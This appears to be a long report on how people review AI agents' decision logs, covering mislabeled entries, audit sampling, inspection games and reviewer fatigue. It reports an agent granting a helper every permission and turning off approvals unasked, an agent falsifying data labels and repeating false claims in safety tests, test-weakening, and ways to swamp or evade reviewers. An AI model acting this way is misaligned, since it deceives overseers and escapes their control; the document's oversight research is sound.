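A consequential decision can also go unflagged when the log records it in parts. Suppose the agent commits the company to a supplier for a year, at a total cost of $9,600. If the supplier's website accepts only monthly orders, the agent places 12 orders of $800. Each is under the $2,000 limit, so the rule flags none of them. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything and every log entry is accurate.

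As with spending caps, the remedy is to apply the rule to the total. Software can add up orders by supplier, by project or by the instruction that led to them, and show the reviewer one entry for $9,600. Auto mode similarly treats a chain of commands as a single action, and if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker evaluates what the script does.

It can also become unclear who chose a task when one agent passes it to another. Anthropic points out that the second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from a user, so everything the second agent then does looks authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task at the handoff, while it is still clear that an agent chose it.

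Sometimes one small step settles many later decisions. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Without asking first, Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions. This could easily appear in a log as "configured helper". A good rule would flag any change to an agent's permissions or approval settings, however minor it looks.

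### Descriptions that understate the change

Reviewers often use a short description to decide what to read, so an entry that understates a change can have the same effect as a wrong label. The evidence for this comes from code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, measured how often projects merge pull requests without any human review. For agents' pull requests, the rate depended heavily on the type of change.

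| Type of change by an agent | Merged without human review |
|---|---|
| Tests | 69% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 41% |
| Bug fixes | 25% |

These figures apply to projects that merge at least some pull requests without review. For pull requests by people, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose which of the agents' changes to review by how risky they seem. That would be a sensible use of limited time, but projects may misjudge the risk. For example, an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it, and a "refactoring" may change what the program does. Today's rates are probably lower, because unreviewed merging of agents' work became much less common during the study.

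Gong and colleagues' analysis of pull request descriptions suggests that refactoring deserves more attention. When descriptions of refactoring pull requests didn't match the code, the most common fault was understated scope (40.5%). For tests and bug fixes, descriptions more often listed changes that the agent hadn't made. Gong and colleagues also found serious mismatches in 3.5% of refactoring pull requests, compared with 1.0% of test pull requests.

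It is tempting to multiply these figures. If 3.5% of refactoring descriptions are seriously wrong, 40.5% of those understate the change and 41% of refactoring gets no review, then about 0.6% of agents' refactoring would be both understated and unread. This isn't a usable estimate, for several reasons:

- The two studies sampled different projects. Gong and colleagues used projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub, and Agarwal and colleagues included projects with as few as 10.
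- The 40.5% includes partial mismatches, which the 3.5% leaves out.
- The 41% doesn't apply to projects that review everything.
- The multiplication assumes that people skip review equally often whether or not the description is accurate. A short, modest description might well make skipping more likely.

OpenAI's confirmation scores don't supply the missing evidence, because they come from test scenarios and measure whether an agent asked before acting. Together, the two studies of code support the weaker conclusion that people often skip reviewing agents' refactoring, and that when the description of a change is wrong, the error often hides part of the change. Neither study measured how many of the hidden changes caused harm.

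In a purchasing log, the counterpart of a refactoring is probably "replaced with equivalent item". The software can check that description by comparing the two items' certifications, sizes and prices, and flag any entry where they differ.

### Training that rewards fewer flags

Training could also teach agents to flag less. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a feedback loop that would have this effect:

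1. People who oversee agents for a long time get tired or lose track of the work. They approve quickly and accept explanations that read well.
2. The developer counts these approvals as successes and uses them to train the system.
3. The system gets better at producing what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. It also creates less friction, meaning fewer moments when a person has to stop and think.
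4. People then exercise even less judgment, and their approvals become a worse guide for the next round of training.

A developer can cause this without wanting to, just by measuring approval when the real aim is correct decisions that someone has properly examined.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and support it by argument, without reporting an experiment that shows it happening. They also write about friction in general, so the step from less friction to fewer flags is an inference. That inference seems fairly safe, because a flag is a request for someone's attention.

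The incentive could work even with an alert reviewer. Suppose 10% of the purchasing agent's consequential decisions are bad, and the reviewer objects to half of the bad ones they read. If the agent flags a consequential decision, the chance of an objection is 5%. If it files the decision as routine, the reviewer has only a 20 in 380 chance of reading it, and the chance of an objection falls to about 0.3%. Training that penalizes objections would therefore favor the routine label, even though the purchases are the same.

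Penalizing the wrong label as well would remove the agent's advantage from misfiling a decision. If the reviewer recognizes every misfiled decision they read, the agent does equally well with either label when the penalty for misfiling is 0.9 times the penalty for an objection. If the reviewer recognizes only half of them, the penalty for misfiling has to be 1.8 times as large as the penalty for an objection. It also has to apply when the purchase itself was fine, which may feel unfair to the person giving the feedback.

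Some evidence suggests that developers can resist the loop. OpenAI's general confirmation scores were 94% for GPT-5.2, 91% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 94% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which doesn't look like a steady decline. But OpenAI trains its models specifically to ask for confirmation, and developers may not do the same for flags in a decision log. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models. They think this weakens the remaining human correction, though it would also make tired people's approvals matter less.

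Most companies that run a review don't train the model themselves, but they can create the same pressure by editing its instructions. A reviewer who complains about false alarms every morning will probably get an agent that flags less, as in the earlier example where precision rose to 50%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. Before accepting a drop in flags as progress, a company could have someone who hasn't seen the labels sort a few hundred old entries, then compare the results with the labels.

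### The hazard label on the 737 MAX

People also file important decisions as routine, and the Boeing 737 MAX is an unusually well-documented case. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS and the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

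During development, Boeing had to classify how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Aviation safety guidance sets how rare each class of failure has to be.

| Class of failure | Maximum acceptable frequency, roughly |
|---|---|
| Major | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Once in a billion flight hours |

According to a 2019 safety recommendation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", on the assumption that pilots would recognize and correct the problem. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the sensor failure that could cause the activation. In the accidents, that failure also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so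 the pilots had to deal with several confusing signals at once.

Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their 2019 final report on the first crash that a more severe classification should have ruled out relying on one sensor. A simulator test supported a more severe classification. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 final report, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds.

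MCAS then became more powerful, but the label stayed the same. The original version could move the tail surface by about 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that some test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of the changes, but that key certification engineers said they didn't. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, with limited range and use, so the FAA hadn't given it much attention.

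The House report also quotes notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting that warned that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. Flagging an AI agent's decision as important can bring similar friction. It is harder to settle whether anyone misled the FAA on purpose. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

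Aircraft certification is only a partial guide, because it takes years and involves far more people than reviewing a purchasing log. But as in certification, a label should expire when the decision changes. If the purchasing agent files an order for 20 hinges as routine and later raises it to 2,000, the software should sort the order again as if it were new.

### Whether agents misfile on purpose

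There appears to be no published case of an agent deliberately filing a consequential decision as routine so that its reviewer would skip it. OpenAI's tests show that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers push it to, but they don't show what agents do with ordinary logs.

The closest published finding comes from Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested Astra before its release. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo gave the model a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. In response to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction. This was a kind of deliberate mislabeling, but the labels described research data, not the importance of the model's own decisions. Apollo also cautions that Astra often recognized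 that it was being tested, so the low rate isn't strong evidence that it behaves well elsewhere.

For now, ordinary causes seem more likely than deliberate misfiling. Anthropic attributes the past incidents it describes to models taking more initiative than the user intended, and says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing goals of their own. But few people have looked for deliberate misfiling. To find it, someone has to collect an agent's labels, sort the same decisions independently and work out why the two sets of labels differ.

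A company can adapt the paired test for rationales to check whether an agent's labels depend on which entries a person will read. It would give a copy of the agent the same 200 saved decisions twice, saying once that a person will read every entry and once that a person will read only the flagged ones. Suppose the agent files 10 consequential decisions as routine in the first version and 30 in the second. Unless repeated runs normally vary that much, the labels depend on what will be read, and the company shouldn't let the agent sort its own log.

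Apollo's results also suggest an easy precaution. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models. The instructions for a decision log could similarly explain that if an important entry is filed as routine, nobody will read it until the part fails or the invoice arrives.

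## Choosing how many entries to read

Some labels will be wrong, so a reviewer needs a plan for the routine entries as well as the flagged ones. The purchasing agent's reviewer can read 40 of the night's 400 entries in an hour, so reading all of them would take ten hours.

### Capacity and backlog

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more AI-written material than they can check, writes the limit as

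V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs for a proper review, and C is the reviewers' total time. For the purchasing log, V × L is 600 minutes and C is 60. When the load is too high, either some items go unread or each one gets less time. Reading all 400 entries in an hour would leave nine seconds for each.

Naito cites research on patent examiners, who may get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After such promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

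Letting entries pile up doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent flags 50 entries a night and the reviewer reads 40 a day, oldest first. After four days 40 entries are waiting, so from the fifth day on the reviewer spends the whole hour on entries from the day before or earlier. The reviewer then reaches every order with a noon cancellation deadline too late to cancel it, despite having time to read 80% of the entries. Sorting the queue by undo deadline works better, with expired entries moved to a separate list that the reviewer can still use to learn what the agent tends to get wrong.

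Hiring more reviewers may only delay the problem. Naito calculates that doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years if the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat. He describes the limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and he is mainly concerned with places such as patent offices, which can't control how much outsiders submit, whereas a company can control how much its own agent does. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long items wait and how long reviewers spend on them. If the load exceeds that maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Software should measure the load, because an agent that gets paused for flagging too much could avoid the pause by flagging less.

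An agent's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much of its work people need to read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For a daily log of 400 entries, that is a difference of about 38 entries, or nearly an hour of reading.

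### What 20 random entries can reveal

The reviewer reads all 20 flagged entries and draws another 20 at random from the 380 routine ones, two of which are misfiled. The chance that the first misfiled entry is outside the sample is 360/380. If it is, the chance that the second is also outside is 359/379. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is therefore

1 − (360/380 × 359/379) = 10.3%.

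The reviewer also has to notice that the entry is in the wrong pile. At a catch rate of 50%, the chance of noticing at least one misfiled entry is about 5% a night. If every night is similar, the chance over 30 nights is 1 − 0.948^30, or about 80%. The table repeats the calculation for a catch rate of 13.6%, which comes from research covered in the next section.

| | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 13.6% |
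|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing a misfiled entry in one night | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Chance over 30 nights | 80% | 35% |
| Nights needed for a 95% chance | 57 | 209 |
| Average number noticed in 30 nights, out of 60 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The 80% is the chance of discovering that the agent misfiles decisions at all. A reviewer who discovers this still notices only one or two of the month's 60 misfiled entries. Random reading is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether the sorting works, but it misses most individual mistakes. When the reviewer finds a misfiled entry, someone should search the older logs for similar ones.

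Financial auditors use samples for the same purpose. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, defines audit sampling as testing less than 100% of a group of items to evaluate some characteristic of the group. By that definition, the 20 random entries are a sample of the routine pile, but the flagged entries are not.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general formula for the chance of catching one particular fault over several audits:

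1 − (1 − dm/n)^c

Here the auditor inspects m of n items, notices a fault in an inspected item with probability d, and repeats the audit c times. If the auditor inspects eight of 20 items and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in each faulty item inspected, the chance of catching a given fault is 32% per audit and 69% over three audits.

Since d and m appear only as a product, reading 20 routine entries at a catch rate of 50% is as effective as reading 10 perfectly, or about 74 at 13.6%. Making entries easier to check may take less effort than reading more of them. The formula also assumes that the fault persists until the next audit. A catalog that doesn't mark certified parts fits this assumption because it will cause the same mistake again. But a single bad order from Monday won't be in Tuesday's log, so the reviewer gets only one chance to draw it.

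### When the reviewer finds nothing

If a share p of the entries is bad and the reviewer notices every bad one, the chance of finding none in n entries is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly calculate the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For one night's 20 entries, 3/n is 15%. The rule slightly overstates the limit for such a small sample, but even by an exact calculation, about 50 of the 380 unread entries could be misfiled. After 30 nights, or 600 entries, with no errors found, the limit is 0.5%, or about 1.9 misfiled entries a night. The agent actually misfiles two a night, so a month of finding none would only just rule out the true rate.

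Even that result assumes the reviewer misses nothing. If the reviewer catches only a fraction d of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(d × n). After the same 600 entries, a reviewer who catches 50% could still be overlooking about four misfiled entries a night, and one who catches 13.6% could be overlooking 14. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance on weighing evidence about the side effects of medical treatments, gives the same 3/n rule. It advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. To answer the first question for a decision log, a company needs to measure the reviewer's catch rate, which it can do by planting known errors.

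The correction for missed errors can be large even when trained auditors do the reading. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the federal audit office, GAO, allowing for what examiners missed raised one such estimate from $145 billion to $278 billion. If the correction is right, the examiners found only about half of the unreported tax. IRS officials aren't sure whether it is too high or too low.

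### Random, risk-weighted and complete reading

The purchasing agent's reviewer could spend the hour in several ways.

| Plan | Consequential decisions read, on average | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 40 random entries from the whole log | 0.8 of 8 | Ignores the flags |
| 20 flagged, 20 random routine | 6.1 of 8 | Rarely reaches a misfiled entry |
| 20 flagged, the 20 riskiest-looking routine | 6 to 8 of 8 | May have the same blind spot every night |
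| All 400 entries | 8 of 8 | Nine seconds per entry |

Reading every entry could be the best plan if people could do it well. Suppose each of the eight consequential decisions contains an error. With a catch rate of 50%, a reviewer following the second plan would find about three of them. A reviewer who read every entry for nine seconds would find more if their catch rate were above 38%, which seems unlikely for a decision about a year-long contract. Software can check every entry without becoming less accurate along the way, so it is better suited to simple comparisons, such as checking that filter sizes match.

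A reviewer who reads the riskiest-looking entries first should find more errors per hour. The risk score might depend on price, new suppliers or unusual quantities. But if orders for a $40 fire-door hinge get low scores, the reviewer will never read them, and nobody will find out that the scores are wrong.

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues studied this problem with the IRS. The agency wants its audits to recover unpaid tax, but it also needs an accurate estimate of the total unpaid. The researchers used audit records from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing which returns to audit. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered a lot of money but substantially biased the estimate. Adding even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias.

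The IRS now combines random and targeted selection in its research audits. GAO reports that for tax year 2021 the IRS selected 1,500 returns by a method that gave every return some chance of being chosen, and another 2,500 that its models predicted would lead to large tax changes. The random part has to be big enough to answer the agency's questions. The research program audited about 45,000 returns for 2001 but about 4,000 for 2021, and officials expect the smaller sample to make their estimates less certain, especially for particular types of income.

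A reviewer can also sample riskier entries at a higher rate while still choosing at random. Suppose 80 of the routine entries show some sign of risk and 300 show none, and the reviewer reads 10 at random from each group. If both misfiled entries are in the group of 80, the chance of drawing at least one rises from 10% to 24%. If both are in the group of 300, it falls to about 7%.

To estimate the total number of misfiled entries from such a sample, the reviewer has to correct for the uneven odds of an entry being read. Each misfiled entry found in the smaller group counts as 80/10, or eight, and each one found in the larger group counts as 30. If a month of reading turns up three in the smaller group and one in the larger, the estimate is 3 × 8 + 1 × 30, or 54. If the reviewer catches only 50% of the misfiled entries they read, the estimate doubles to 108. The estimate is very rough because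 more than half of it depends on the single entry found in the larger group. Henderson and colleagues accept the same drawback in their method, which gives unbiased estimates that vary more.

If the main worry is money, order size is a natural guide to which entries to read. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor who wants to know what share of a company's reported money is misstated. To be completely certain, the auditor should read the largest transactions first and stop when the rest add up to less than the acceptable error. An auditor who accepts a small risk of being wrong, such as 1%, can stop much earlier by sampling at random, with larger transactions more likely to be picked. The method can also use an AI system's risk scores, and it reduces their influence to nothing if they turn out to be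 unrelated to the errors. The hinge would still have little chance of being picked, because the method measures misstated money and not danger.

Whatever the mix, the company should pick some of the routine entries at random, and every routine entry should have some chance of being picked. Otherwise, it can't estimate how many important decisions the agent misfiles as routine.

### When the inspected party responds to the odds

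The arithmetic so far assumes that the agent behaves the same way no matter how the reviewer chooses entries. A person under inspection might adapt, for example by breaking rules only on days when nobody checks. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who can visit on only some days and another party who gains by breaking a rule. If the visits are predictable, the other party breaks the rule on the days between them, but if the other party always complies, the visits waste money. Neither side has a fixed choice that works against every response, so both choose at random.

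In a one-day version of the game, suppose that breaking the rule gains r if nobody notices and costs b × r if the inspector does. Complying is at least as good when the chance p of being caught satisfies

p ≥ 1/(1 + b).

If the penalty is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter misconduct. The chance of catching a single misfiled entry in the purchasing log is 20/380 × 50%, or 2.6%, so the penalty would have to be at least 37 times the gain.

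Von Stengel also considers an inspector who commits publicly to a random schedule. The other party then complies as long as some inspections remain, and breaks the rule freely once they have run out. The morning reviewer has an advantage because the software draws the sample after all 400 decisions are in the log, so the inspections can't run out during the night. The reviewer would lose this advantage by always reading the first 20 routine entries or never checking Saturday's log.

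Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, add a choice of punishment. Their example is a hospital that checks whether employees looked at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital first chooses how likely it is to audit each record access and how severe the punishment x will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The employee can know the policy and chooses the most rewarding violation. With U for the employee's payoff before punishment, a violation is worth

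p(U_audited − x) + (1 − p)U_unaudited.

Suppose snooping is worth 0.1 if nobody audits it and nothing if somebody does. At an audit rate of 50%, a punishment of 0.1 is enough to deter it. The punishment has to be 0.4 at a rate of 20%, and 0.9 at 10%. At 5% it would have to be 1.9, which is more than the scale allows, so no available punishment is enough.

Harsher punishment can substitute for more audits, but it also harms the hospital. In the model, this harm grows with the punishment level x even if the hospital catches nobody, because fear of punishment makes it a worse place to work. The best plan also depends on how tempting each target is to a violator. The hospital audits the tempting targets often enough that none is a clearly better choice than the others, and may leave the least tempting unaudited. This deters violations but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how common they are,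 which is another reason to keep a random sample of everything. The original model allows only one audit at a time, and *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends it to several.

Penalties can also make inspectors less diligent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies an inspection game to an AI model and an AI auditor. It describes a "paradox of penalties" in which, in equilibrium, a larger penalty lowers the rate of auditing and leaves the rate of good behavior unchanged. In the laboratory experiments it cites, people inspected less when punishments were higher, although offenders also responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts. A company that introduces consequences for misfiling should therefore fix in advance the number of random entries the reviewer will read, so that it doesn't gradually fall.

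The comparison with an AI agent works best during training, because training can favor misfiling even if the agent never reasons about its chances of being caught. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends some random audits so that agents don't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. An agent could also learn about the review from its instructions or from notes it keeps between tasks.

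The comparison is much weaker for honest mistakes. If an agent doesn't know that a hinge holds a fire door, it will record the order as routine no matter how often its entries are audited.

It is also unclear what would count as punishment. Reid and colleagues point out that an AI system can't be sanctioned or held answerable for what it does. A reviewer's objection usually changes nothing about the model unless somebody retrains it or edits its instructions. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows that auditing at a uniform rate p deters only those who would lose at least D/p if caught, where D is the gain from cheating. If an agent loses nothing when caught, even auditing everything won't deter it.

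The people who run the agent do respond to consequences. If the agent loses permission to sign contracts for a month whenever a reviewer finds a misfiled one, the purchasing team has a good reason to improve the labels. As in the hospital, this has a drawback, because employees then have to sign the contracts themselves. But an audit of agents can prevent more mistakes than an audit of people, since catching one employee doesn't stop the others. If every copy of an agent has the same instructions, correcting them once can prevent the mistake everywhere.

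### A reviewer who gets tired

Reading more can also make a reviewer worse at reviewing. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for blocking approvals. He labeled 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately difficult, as safe (42), needing approval (52) or never to be run (31). Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer.

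The reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at the 65th. Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions to send to the reviewer that let the fewest dangerous ones through.

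| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every entry for review was worse than sending the best share of them, at every level of review capacity. The failure rates are high partly because the actions were hard to score, and Turan claims only the general pattern.

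He also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. When the system sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions and up to about 80% with more. When the system sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 it succeeded as often as when 88% were sent. A purchasing agent that flags every paper order could tire its reviewer in the same way without any attacker.

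No people took part in these tests. Turan says that the pattern follows from the assumed fatigue formula and that a study with real reviewers is still needed. He notes that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the model overestimates their accuracy. To see how much reviewers might disagree about risk, he had an AI model play three different characters and label the actions as each one. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One character labeled 87 of the actions safe, and another labeled only 45 safe.

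Turan credits the idea of a reviewer who gets tired to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which also simulates its human reviewers. In that model, people improve during a short warm-up, then decline, and their fatigue disappears overnight. In one example, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% and then falls toward 70%.

Turan's warning applies less directly to a decision log. In an approval queue, a dangerous action may arrive when the reviewer is already tired, but the morning reviewer can read the most important log entries first, so extra reading can't reduce the attention they get. Suppose the purchasing agent's reviewer has a capacity of 25, and all eight consequential decisions contain errors. Under Turan's formula, reading all 400 entries in random order would find 2.3 of the eight on average. Reading the 20 flagged entries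 first and then the other 380 would find 6.5, slightly more than the 6.1 from the one-hour plan, but it would take ten hours.

The random entries then come last, when the reviewer is most tired. For the 20 random entries in the one-hour plan, the formula gives an average reliability of 88% with a capacity of 25 and 59% with a capacity of 10. A reviewer who tires as quickly as in the second case would probably do better to read the random entries after a break, as long as none of their undo windows closes before then.

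## Why reviewers stop looking closely

In Turan's formula, fatigue is a single quantity that grows with each request. Research on people who monitor machines, read X-rays and answer warnings describes several separate causes of poor checking, some of which affect reviewers who aren't tired. Suppose the purchasing agent's reviewer passes the filter order even though the entry shows an order for two-inch filters and a confirmation for one-inch filters.

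| Cause | What happened | When it is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | The reviewer didn't read the confirmation, because the agent's orders are usually right | Other work competes for the reviewer's attention |
| Automation bias | The reviewer saw the one-inch confirmation but assumed the agent had a reason | The agent's advice has been good so far |
| Falling vigilance | The reviewer would have noticed at 8:05 but not at 8:50 | The session is long and uneventful |
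| Rarity | The reviewer stopped after the first line, because hardly any entries contain errors | Errors are rare |
| Alert fatigue | The reviewer dismissed a size warning after dismissing 30 others that morning | Warnings are numerous and repetitive |

### Relying on a system that is usually right

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias. They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't overcome it.

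The classic demonstration is a flight simulation that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in whenever it missed a fault. They noticed about a third of the missed faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. Participants who only had to watch the gauges did well in both conditions.

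A reviewer who answers email while reading the log will probably miss more than one who only reads the log. Reviewers will probably also scrutinize an agent with a steady record less than an erratic one. That may be reasonable, but it makes the steady agent's occasional mistakes more likely to go unnoticed.

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. A reviewer who overlooked a contract the agent filed as routine would be making an error of omission, and one who approved the one-inch filters would be making an error of commission. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, and that it affected teams as well as individuals.

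*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
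|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the evidence in front of them in every case, and even the most experienced got more than half of these mammograms wrong. But a mammogram rating is a matter of judgment, so a suggestion can sway it fairly easily. The purchasing agent's reviewer would probably be better at catching a plain mismatch in filter sizes than at questioning a claim that Supplier B "offered the best terms".

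Alberdi et al. (2009) question the word "complacency", arguing that the effects it describes may often come from complex ways of making decisions under uncertainty. For instance, a reviewer who has read 2,000 correct paper orders has good reason to spend less time on the next one. "Complacent" suggests a lack of effort, but the reviewer may divide an hour of review sensibly and still miss the bad order.

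### Long sessions and rare errors

In a study of the problems of radar operators, reported in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a clock hand that moved in regular steps and press a key at the occasional double step. After the first half-hour, their miss rate rose by roughly 10 percentage points and didn't recover. Later research agrees that detection falls as the watch gets longer and the signal gets rarer, according to the short summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

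Mackworth's result probably overstates the problem for a decision log. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments appear briefly and vanish, while a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. A log entry also stays in view, so a reviewer whose attention drifted during the filter entry can read it again, which Mackworth's observers could not do with a double step. Vigilance research is therefore a better guide to live monitoring, where a person watches an agent work for hours.

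Rarity is a more direct threat to log review. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested its effect in a simulation of airport baggage screening. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which adds that trained radiologists and security officers are also susceptible. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers in the laboratory can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

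The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes searchers who inspect less of the image before deciding that it contains no target. It also reports that radiologists never look directly at more than a third of the cancers they miss. High stakes may not fully compensate, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rarity affected how people searched more than reward did.

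In the purchasing agent's log, six of the 20 flagged entries are consequential (30%), but only two of the 380 routine ones are (0.5%). A reviewer who spots half the problems among the flagged entries may spot a much smaller share among the routine ones. A company therefore shouldn't use the catch rate from flagged entries to interpret a random sample of routine ones.

A more reliable agent is still worth having. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of errors when half the entries are wrong, and 40% when 1% are. In 1,000 entries, the reviewer would miss 50 of the unreliable agent's 500 errors and four of the reliable agent's 10. These experiments used pictures, so the fourfold increase in the miss rate may not apply exactly to written entries, which take longer to read and contain many kinds of errors.

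### Repeated warnings

The evidence on alert fatigue comes largely from hospitals and clinics, where software interrupts doctors with warnings and reminders. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. From January 2010 to June 2013, they received almost 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccinations, and roughly 326,000 drug warnings. They typically accepted around 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

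Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who received different numbers and kinds of reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

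Fatigue may not explain all of the 30% drop. A doctor who has time to act on only one reminder per visit would accept 33% of them when there are three and 25% when there are four. That is a drop of a quarter, even if the doctor reads every reminder with equal care. Ancker and colleagues also couldn't judge which dismissals were mistakes, because many reminders don't suit the patient.

Their study followed six new reminders and found no sign that clinicians simply got used to them. Only the response to a flu vaccination reminder peaked early and then declined, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But in an earlier study that they cite, the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence for habituation is mixed, although *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that code reviewers approved more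 of agents' pull requests as the reviewers gained experience.

These results suggest that the flags in a decision log are a bigger worry than its 400 entries. If the agent marks every order from a certain supplier as "new supplier" for a month, the reviewer will probably start dismissing that flag, and might then dismiss it on a year-long contract. In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians dismissed 88% of a reminder's repeats if they had dismissed it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it.

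### Checking a language model's work

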